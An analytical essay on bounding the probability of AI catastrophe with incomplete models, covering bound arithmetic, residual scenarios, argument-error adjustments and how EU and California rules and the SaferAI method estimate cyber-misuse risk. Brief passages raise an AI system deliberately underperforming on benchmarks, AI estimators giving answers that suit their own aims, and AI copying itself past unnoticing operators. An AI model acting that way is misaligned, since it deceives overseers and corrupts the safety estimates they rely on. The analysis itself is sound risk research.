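An error like this is hard to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* could express technical progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, but there is no similar percentage for a government that acts differently than the forecasters expected. The scenario may also have affected the outcome. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy but also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to reach a better future. If some of the people who slowed down in 2026 had read the race ending and wanted to avoid it, that ending could turn out to be wrong partly because it was persuasive. Measuring this effect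 would require knowing what those people would have done otherwise.

The events of 2026 also partly support Carlsmith in his dispute with Soares over whether people would react well enough to smaller accidents. An incident that did little damage helped persuade the head of a rival company to call for a slowdown. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is roughly right, the six-week delay is too short to answer Soares. A legally required 90-day waiting period would be a much stronger response. A model with a single yes-or-no question about whether companies slow down would not distinguish a three-day delay from a five-month one.

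## Lower and upper bounds from an incomplete model

A model that leaves out some of the ways companies and governments could respond to AI may still put lower and upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe, though it can't give a single reliable probability. Simple arithmetic gives the bounds.

### Routes and requirements

Suppose an analyst understands only one way a catastrophe could happen, and in 5 of 100 equally likely futures events follow that route to the end. Some of the other 95 futures may also end in catastrophe, for reasons the analyst knows nothing about, but the total can't be lower than 5. For a catastrophe C and a complete route R that leads to it,

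P(C) ≥ P(R).

Carlsmith's 5.1% is a lower bound of this kind.

An upper bound comes from something a catastrophe can't happen without. If N is such a necessary condition, every future with a catastrophe is also a future with N, so

P(C) ≤ P(N).

Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070. They can't disempower humanity before anyone is able to build them, so the probability that they do so by 2070 is at most 65%. By his estimates, this risk is therefore between 5.1% and 65%, and he doesn't have to estimate the routes he left out to get this range.

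Lower bounds are easier to defend, because the analyst only has to understand one route to catastrophe. An upper bound has to hold for every route, including those nobody has thought of, so a single exception makes it invalid. Even the 65% bound has an exception, since a government might build APS systems that nobody would call affordable. An upper bound is also useless to anyone who thinks its condition is certain to be met. For example, a reader who thinks events since 2021 have shown Carlsmith's first premise to be true would set P(N), and therefore the bound, at 100%.

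### "And" and "or" without assuming independence

Analysts often multiply the probabilities of several events as if the events were independent. If they don't know how the events are related, they can use the Boole–Fréchet bounds instead. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to the logician George Boole in 1854 and its formal development to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951. For any two events A and B,

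max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)),

where max means the larger of the two values and min the smaller.

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI systems become able to copy themselves onto outside computers, and a 0.4 chance that operators would fail to notice. In 100 equally likely futures, 80 meet the first condition and 40 meet the second. Only 20 futures don't meet the first condition, so at least 20 of the 40 meet both, and at most all 40 do. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes the conditions are independent, gives 0.32. If a catastrophe requires both conditions but might not follow from them, its probability is at most 0.4, and the lower limit of 0.2 no longer applies.

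For "or", suppose two routes to catastrophe have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05. If every future with the first route also has the second, the chance of at least one is 0.05. If the routes never occur together, it is 0.08. Here only the lower limit carries over to the total risk, because there may be other routes. The probability of catastrophe is at least 0.05, but it could be well above 0.08.

Assuming that failures are independent matters much more when harm requires all of them than when any one is enough. In the earlier fault tree, monitoring of an AI agent failed 10% of the time and the shutdown mechanism 20%. If either failure is enough for harm, the probability of harm is between 20% and 30%, close to the 28% that independence gives. If harm requires both failures, the probability is between 0 and 10%, so the 2% that independence gives could be five times too low. The possible error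 grows as developers add safeguards. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in a million uses. If they share a weakness, all three could fail in 1% of uses, which is 10,000 times as often.

With n conditions, the lower limit for all of them holding is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. This falls quickly. Six conditions at 90% each hold together with a probability between 40% and 90%, but at 80% each the lower limit is already zero. For the earlier attack with five steps at 30% each, the bounds are 0 and 30%, and both of the earlier answers lie inside them. (Carlsmith doesn't need these bounds, because each of his probabilities already assumes the earlier premises.)

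The same lower limit can show how much confidence a claim of safety deserves. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of one, an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. One of their methods adds up the doubts about the components. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. Multiplying the seven confidences gives almost the same answer because the doubts are small. At 90% confidence in each component, however, adding up the doubts leaves 30% confidence in the whole, while multiplying leaves 48%.

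Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions that involve judging the future. They say several arguments for the same claim might help. If either of two arguments would be enough and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the claim has at least a 90% chance of being true, or at least a 99% chance if the arguments fail independently.

### A worked range

The bounds widen when the listed scenarios don't account for all of the probability. Suppose an analyst describes three mutually exclusive futures up to 2050 and gives each a probability and a risk of catastrophe. The numbers in this example are made up.

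| Future | Probability | Risk of catastrophe within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| Progress continues and outside testing is compulsory | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Companies race without outside testing | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0150 |
| Everything not listed | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.30 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.0335 to 0.3335** |

The listed futures contribute 0.0335 and the residual adds anything from 0 to its full probability of 0.30, so the risk is between 3.35% and 33.35%. In general, if L is the contribution of the listed futures, u the probability of the residual and r the risk within it,

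P(C) = L + u × r, so L ≤ P(C) ≤ L + u.

The width of the range is u, so the residual accounts for all of it. More research on the listed futures can't narrow the range. If the analyst learns that the race is twice as dangerous as the table assumes, both ends rise by 1.5 percentage points and the gap between them stays at 30 points.

To narrow the range, the analyst has to learn something about the unlisted futures, for example by describing some of them. Suppose a fourth scenario takes half of the residual and has a 4% risk. It raises the bottom of the range by 0.15 × 4% = 0.6 percentage points, to 3.95%, and lowers the top to 18.95%. As long as the numbers are right, each new scenario gives a range that lies inside the old one.

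The other way to narrow the range is to limit r. If the analyst is confident that the risk in the residual is no more than 0.2, the residual adds at most 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the top of the range falls from 0.3335 to 0.0935. This one assumption, about futures that nobody has described, removes 24 of the range's 30 percentage points. If the analyst also thinks the unlisted futures are at least as dangerous as a stall in progress, which has a 2% risk, the bottom rises to 0.0395. The range is then 0.30 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.054 wide, which is the probability of the residual times the gap between the upper and lower limits on r.

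### What could justify a cap

Economists and statisticians have studied the same calculation as a problem of missing data. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have a job. Only 70% answer, and 60% of those say yes. Then at least 42% of the people surveyed have a job (0.7 × 0.6), and at most 72% do, if everyone who didn't answer has one. Manski derives bounds of this kind from the law of total probability and shows that the gap between them equals the share of missing answers. Surveying a hundred times as many people would not narrow the gap if 30% of them still didn't answer.

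Most researchers avoid such a wide range by assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. In the table of futures, the listed futures have an average risk of 0.0335 / 0.70, or 4.8%. If the unlisted futures are equally dangerous on average, the total is also 4.8%. Manski thinks this kind of assumption is rarely credible when something other than chance determined which data are missing. It is also hard to defend for AI scenarios, because analysts list the futures that are easiest to imagine, and these could well be safer or more dangerous than the rest.

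*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes assumptions of intermediate strength, which it calls bounded-variation assumptions. These limit how far the missing part may differ from the observed part. For example, the analyst might assume that the unlisted futures are within ten percentage points of the listed average.

| Assumption about the risk in unlisted futures | Total risk |
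|---|---|
| None | 3.35% to 33.35% |
| At most 20% | 3.35% to 9.35% |
| Within ten points of the listed average | 3.35% to 7.8% |
| Equal to the listed average | 4.8% |
| Zero | 3.35% |

The narrower answers rest on stronger assumptions, which make them less credible. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An analyst who leaves out the residual makes the assumption in the last row, perhaps without noticing.

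The top of the widest range is hard to believe, since it requires every unlisted future to end in catastrophe, but a lower cap needs an argument. The analyst might argue that at most a tenth of the unlisted futures are certain to end in catastrophe, and that the others are no more dangerous than the race, at 10%. The risk in the residual is then at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which would support a cap of 0.2. This is better than an unexplained cap because a critic can dispute the tenth directly, but the tenth is still a judgement about futures that the analyst hasn't described.

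Several rough models of the same event sometimes give narrower bounds together than any one of them gives alone. Manski gives an example in which data on three doctors' patients put the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result.

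An analyst of AI risk could similarly take the lower bound from a model of particular routes and the upper bound from a model of necessary conditions. Both models would have to use the same definition of the catastrophe and cover the same years, but published estimates often differ on these points. If two ranges for the same event don't overlap, at least one of the models contains a false assumption.

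### NASA's allowance for unknown causes

Engineers sometimes have enough experience to estimate the residual instead of capping it. Everett and Dezfuli, whose method comes out of work at NASA, add a branch for unknown causes to a fault tree and join it to the known causes with an "or". They call the probability of failure from known causes PK, from unknown causes PU and from any cause PT. If known and unknown causes are independent,

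PT = PK + PU − PK × PU.

Solving for the unknown part gives

PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK).

In their example, PK is 0.1 and PT is 0.3, so PU is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Unknown causes are more than twice as likely to make the system fail as known ones. When they replaced the single numbers with distributions that had the same averages, PU averaged 0.23.

Everett and Dezfuli defend the independence assumption by arguing that engineers have studied the known causes well enough to notice anything closely related to them. That seems optimistic, since a rushed schedule can make both kinds of failure more likely. But the assumption makes only a modest difference in this example. Without it, the Boole–Fréchet bounds put PU between 0.2 and 0.3.

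The total, PT, has to come from outside the model. For rockets, it can be estimated from a long launch record. Everett and Dezfuli note that even mature launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, and they think a new design is unlikely to fail less often than about once in 500 launches. If the known causes in a model of that design added up to only 1 in 2,000, a total of 1 in 500 would mean that unknown causes made up about three-quarters of the risk.

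Benjamin and colleagues found that for new, complex systems with little or no operating experience, unknown and underappreciated risks are typically about four times the known risk, a figure they base partly on the Shuttle's record. A model of the known causes would then capture only a fifth of the total risk. Their suggested ratio ranges from about 1, for familiar technology built without much time pressure, to as much as 9, for new technology built in an extreme hurry. They warn against applying these ratios to a model whose builders knowingly left out important sources of risk, and most models of AI catastrophe are of this kind.

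There is no record of systems similar to AI from which to take PT. An analyst could instead use a judgement, such as the expert panel's median of 2% by 2050. If a model of known routes gives 1.2%, the formula puts the risk from unknown causes at 0.8%. This only divides the experts' judgement into two parts, and the total is still the 2% the analyst put in. If the known routes add up to 3.35%, as in the table of futures, the formula gives a negative probability for unknown causes. Everett and Dezfuli treat such a result as a sign that the model and the outside estimate rest on conflicting assumptions, but the formula can't show whether to change the model or the estimate.

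They argue that needing an outside total isn't much of a restriction, because someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This is too strong, since the policymaker who expects side effects from cooling the planet has good reason to think a list is incomplete, even without knowing how much risk is missing.

With this method, engineers can also lower PU as a system keeps working, because each success makes a large hidden fault less likely. This is harder with AI, because years of safe use are only weak evidence about a later system with new abilities.

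### When the argument itself may be wrong

Everything so far assumes that the analyst has reasoned correctly about the futures on the list. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a published risk estimate is really a conditional probability, since it gives the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is not sound", they have

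P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, P(X) can't be lower than P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), however small the report's figure is.

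A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake.

They also describe a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had worried that its collisions might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to estimate.

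The analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it relied on further theories that could also be wrong.

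An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model applies the theory badly, or someone miscalculates. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of the time didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The earlier *AI 2027* model had a mistaken assumption and a bug.

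Ord and colleagues say that a possible flaw in an argument matters little if its estimate is already moderately high, since a small chance of error might only turn 10% into 10.001%. But the chance of error is not small for arguments about AI. If an argument gives a 5% risk and has a 10% chance of being unsound, the total risk is between 4.5% and 14.5%. If it is as likely to be unsound as sound, the total is between 2.5% and 52.5%. The calculation is the same as for the unlisted futures, with the case where the argument is unsound (¬A) as the residual.

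The possibility of error also limits very high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves humanity a one-in-ten-thousand chance of surviving. If he gives humanity at least a one-in-ten chance of surviving if his argument is wrong, he must put the chance that it is wrong at no more than one in a thousand, and few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence.

A second, independent argument reduces the part of the risk estimate that comes from possible errors in the first. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva gave three arguments against a disaster from tiny black holes. Several theories imply that the black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests they would keep an electric charge, in which case natural ones would have been trapped by the matter they hit and proved harmless. If they were both stable and neutral,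 any that could quickly swallow the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. Two arguments for AI safety that rely on the same test results could easily share a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies to both parts of the second term, because a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong or the risk if it is. A forecaster who properly allows for the model being wrong will therefore always end up with a guess, even if the model is good.

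Ord and colleagues concede much of this. They write that no argument can fully account for its own flaws, because that would require another argument at a higher level. Retraction rates provide some outside evidence about P(¬A), at least for research that other scientists check. Ord and colleagues have nothing comparable for P(X | ¬A), and admit that we have very little idea what it is.

The exercise is still useful even though the further argument could be wrong too. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that their own reasoning fails, in which case readers should trust the report's estimate of one in a billion. The 10% chance that it holds still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. The adjustment is less informative for AI, where the starting estimate is much higher and nobody has a good measure of how often such arguments fail.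 Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the final number would be a judgement. The upper and lower limits require only one such judgement, about P(¬A), because they cover every value of P(X | ¬A) from 0 to 1.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability may not show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two other quantities, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

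His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't, so at most four can, and the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you instead give each unseen side an even chance of having a star, the probability is 5/12.

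Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

For the table of futures, C is 0.0335, I is 0.30 and N is 0.6665. Belief is 3.35% and Plausibility is 33.35%, the two ends of the range. The probability is 0.0335 / 0.70, or 4.8%, which an analyst also gets by assuming that the unlisted futures resemble the listed ones.

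People who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may therefore agree about the evidence for it. Lohn's example is a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics might be about 50% certain that extinction won't happen and 50% ignorant, while the concerned group might be only 0.15% certain that it won't happen and almost entirely ignorant. The study didn't collect these numbers, so nobody knows whether they describe the two groups, but the groups' stated reasons suggest that they did disagree about the evidence.

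With the die, Belief and Plausibility are true lower and upper bounds on the probability. Lohn warns that this isn't always so, particularly after someone combines conflicting opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of no catastrophe, while another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for conflict between the two.

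Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such opinions, discards the conflict and scales up the rest. Belief and Plausibility are then both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. If the first expert is right, the risk is 15%, far above both bounds. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

The results also depend on what the experts mean by the percentage they don't assign to catastrophe. If the 85% and 80% stand for ignorance rather than certainty of safety, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. Belief is now higher than either expert's own figure because the rule treats their opinions as independent evidence for catastrophe. AI experts' opinions are rarely independent, since they have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives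 an answer between their individual ones.

Lohn acknowledges that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, because they have had less practice at it. His three numbers let an analyst ask an expert how much of an estimate reflects ignorance, but the expert's answer is still a judgement.

### When the inputs are guesses

A model that leaves out scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk only if its estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Many current AI risk models work as lower bounds, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The scenarios in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, probably underestimate the total risk if rare, extreme outcomes account for much of it. But people tend to overestimate the probability of vivid, detailed scenarios, so the estimates for the included ones may be too high.

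Carlsmith's upper bound of 65% has the same weakness. Soares's central estimate, the product of his six numbers, is 69%, which is above that bound. Both calculations are correct, but Soares gives an 85% chance that APS systems become feasible, which makes his own upper bound 85%.

An analyst can allow for doubtful inputs by giving them ranges as well. If each risk in the listed futures could be half or twice the figure in the table, those futures contribute between 1.7% and 6.7%, and the total is between 1.7% and 36.7%. The probability of the residual is also a guess, because an analyst can't count the futures they failed to imagine the way survey researchers can count the people who didn't answer. If the residual has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the probabilities of the listed futures shrink in proportion, the original range of 3.35% to 33.35% becomes 2.4% to 52.4%.

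Anyone who accepts every listed number in the table must still put the total risk between 3.35%, if no unlisted future ends in catastrophe, and 33.35%, if every one does. This rules out both 2%, the expert panel's median for 2050, and 50%. If they put the total at 20%, they must think that the unlisted futures carry a risk of about 56%, since (0.20 − 0.0335) / 0.30 = 0.555.

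## Risk models used for AI safety rules and release decisions

A company that wants to release an AI model has to reach some conclusion about its risks, even if the risk could be anywhere from 3% to 33%. Europe and California now require the largest developers to put such conclusions in writing, but neither prescribes a method for reaching them.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must model how systemic risks could lead to harm and estimate how large those risks are. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these, and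 Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. A company could therefore submit anything from the results of thousands of simulations to a table entry such as "unlikely, high impact".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. Jackson and colleagues describe these as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but sets no probability above which a developer must stop.

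Aircraft makers also have to meet a limit on probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites US aviation guidance under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

AI companies have mostly set limits on what their models can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' published thresholds for cyberattacks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" (extra help for attackers), Amazon's to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", and two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model has reached any of these. Magic, a smaller company, sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Meta starts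 from the harmful outcome and works back to the abilities that would make it possible. But even a precise threshold for ability doesn't measure risk, because risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets could defend themselves.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Malcolm Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* in December 2025. Their six-step method estimates damage per year. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, though they believe it would also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

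The analyst begins by choosing scenarios. Murray's team used lists of attackers, targets and types of attack that give 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, favoured those with a record of real attacks, and added a few that AI might make possible for the first time. They admit that this favours familiar scenarios, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This judgement about the risk left out of the model becomes harder to defend the further ahead the model extends.

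The next step splits each misuse scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The analyst then estimates each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives a baseline. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the attack | 100 | 120 |
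| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$10 million** | **$32.4 million** |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the total more than triples. A test that measures only ability would probably detect the higher chance of success but miss the extra groups and attempts.

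Most attacks have several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities. If attackers can also choose between independent routes with chances P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Two independent routes to catastrophe with chances of 1% and 2% give a combined chance of 2.98%. Analysts normally add a term called a leak for routes they have not modelled. A leak of 1% would raise the result to 3.95%. Murray's team set the leak to zero to keep their first version simple, but acknowledged that they had not included every route.

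Adding detail can make such omissions worse. An expert who knows how often a given kind of attacker gets past a stage has implicitly counted every way of doing it. If the analyst splits that stage into separate methods, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the list. Murray's team therefore avoid splitting a stage when they have data on how often attackers get past it but not on the methods used.

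The researchers based the baseline on incident reports and other records, and at least one specialist reviewed each scenario. To test the process, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one person, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a mistaken belief that the reviewer shares. The risk of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because it doesn't exist without AI and so has no baseline.

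The fourth and fifth steps link the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The analyst picks a benchmark relevant to each factor and ranks its tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate the factor for an imaginary AI system that reliably solves tasks up to a given difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They do this for about five difficulty levels, and the analyst fills in the values between them. For example, if experts expect attackers to complete a step 20% of the time with a system at one level and 40% with a system at the next, the estimate for a system halfway between would be about 30%.

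Each expert first answers alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The group discusses the answers, and everyone can then revise their own. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question.

The mapping is useful only while the benchmark can still distinguish between systems. Once AI systems solve every task, a better system gets the same score as its predecessor, and so the same estimated risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have already saturated in this way.

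In the last step, a computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert. This preserves the links between an expert's answers, which the simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* lost. But Murray's team leave out some links between the factors themselves. For instance, if attacks become more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt them.

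### Results for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

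Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the values for one of the scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable systems, which worry regulators most.

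Because human experts are scarce, the team also collected estimates from language models playing the part of cybersecurity specialists. The models gave probabilities close to the experts' but smaller increases in the quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower. They also expressed more confidence than the experts did. Nobody knows which group's estimates are more accurate, and Jackson and colleagues find it somewhat circular to ask AI systems to estimate the risk from AI. Future systems might also give answers that suit their own aims.

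Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which ones they dispute, which is hard to do when a risk is only called "significant". Adding up the nine scenarios also doesn't give the total risk from cyberattacks, let alone from AI. The team had hoped to produce a total that decision-makers could compare with a limit. But they found that experts could give credible estimates only for scenarios described in great detail, which left no time to cover many of them.

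One hidden error could affect all nine scenarios. If the people running a benchmark don't bring out an AI system's full ability, or if the system deliberately does badly, every estimate that depends on the benchmark score will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that if a model included this possibility, the probability assigned to it would matter more than any other number in the model.

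### Modelling shared causes and searching for hazards

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* tries to cover more scenarios by modelling what many attacks have in common. Its proposed Bayesian network uses variables such as what AI systems can do and how strong the defences are to estimate the probability that the threat has crossed some limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the AI model. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but it doesn't propose a specific limit.

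Analysts can update such a network when new evidence arrives. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage within a year, and the network's estimate is 3%. A new test result is three times as likely if such damage will occur as if it won't. The odds rise from 3:97 to 9:97, or a probability of about 8.5%, so the estimated risk now exceeds the limit.

A network of this kind can cover an attack nobody has described, as long as the attack works through variables already in the network. If better defences make attacks generally less likely to succeed, the estimate will reflect that without a separate scenario for each attack. But the network can lack an important variable. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored campaign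 in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. An analyst who assumed in January that people would direct every attack would have had to redraw the network before the end of the year.

The hazard taxonomy by Wisakanto and others is meant to find such gaps in advance by starting from an AI system's features instead of known attacks. The assessor also considers how the features might combine and records the assumptions behind each judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls this approach systematic but says it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

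To cope with weak evidence, Wisakanto and colleagues put probabilities into broad bands, using the formula

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying probabilities of 90%, 10% and 2% gives 0.18%, which would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%. If the last figure is three times too low, the correct answer is 0.54%, which is still in that band. If the last two are both three times too low, the correct answer is 1.6%, in the next band up. A moderate error in one guess can therefore leave the result in the same band, but errors in several guesses multiply and can move it to another.

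### Lower bounds where regulators need upper bounds

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts suggested that many current methods in effect give only lower bounds on risk. Lower bounds can help a company find the most dangerous route or compare two countermeasures, but a regulator needs an upper bound to set a threshold or give an assurance of safety.

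Suppose a regulator forbids any risk above 5%. The listed futures in the earlier table contributed 3.35%, but the unlisted ones could raise the total to 33.35%, so the regulator can't conclude that the risk is within the limit. If the listed futures had contributed 6%, the regulator could refuse permission without knowing anything about the rest. An incomplete model can therefore show that a system exceeds a limit, provided the model's inputs aren't overestimates, but it can't show that a system stays below one.

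Jackson and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to judge how much of the risk a model covers, and whether to read its result as a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Readers often can't tell now. A company could report a lower bound as its best estimate even if its arithmetic is correct.

The participants also broadly agreed that the field will need several models. A model for judging whether a system has crossed a threshold should be as clear as possible near that threshold, whereas a model for choosing between countermeasures must represent how each one works. Using one model for both purposes could distort the answers.

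Comparing models of the same risk can also show which conclusions depend on their assumptions. Suppose that under one model, measure A would prevent $40 million of damage a year and measure B $10 million, while under another the figures are $900 million and $300 million. The estimates differ greatly, but A prevents more damage in both. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. That seems right for a company with a fixed safety budget, but such agreement doesn't help a regulator decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The ranking may also be wrong if both models leave out the same route to harm.

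Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better in the past. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, but there are no past AI catastrophes to score the models against. The weights would have to be equal or based on somebody's judgement.

### Why validation is hard

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. Checking a model of AI catastrophe in the same way would mean waiting for the disasters that the model is meant to help prevent. Years without a disaster provide little evidence either. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of getting through ten years safely is about 90%, and if it is 0.1%, the chance is about 99%, so ten safe years would hardly favour one estimate over the other.

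Near misses could provide more data, as they have for nuclear reactors, but Jackson and colleagues say that few people have documented them well for AI. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage done, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part. As AI becomes part of everyday work, researchers will also find it harder to identify attacks carried out without it to use as a baseline. They may have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI help with those who don't.

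Such experiments can test one part of a model. If experts expect AI to double a beginner's chance of completing some task, a randomised trial can show whether it does. Murray's team want to publish their predictions before such trials begin, so they can't adjust them afterwards. They also suggest checking larger predictions against real-world trends. A model that predicts ten times as much damage is probably wrong if the damage doesn't change. But AI systems and defences both improve quickly, so it would be hard to say which caused a change in the trend.

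Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which affect the result. If doubling a number barely changes the total, an error in that number matters less. But a model whose total stays stable can still be badly wrong if it omits a route to catastrophe, because varying the numbers for known routes doesn't reveal missing ones.

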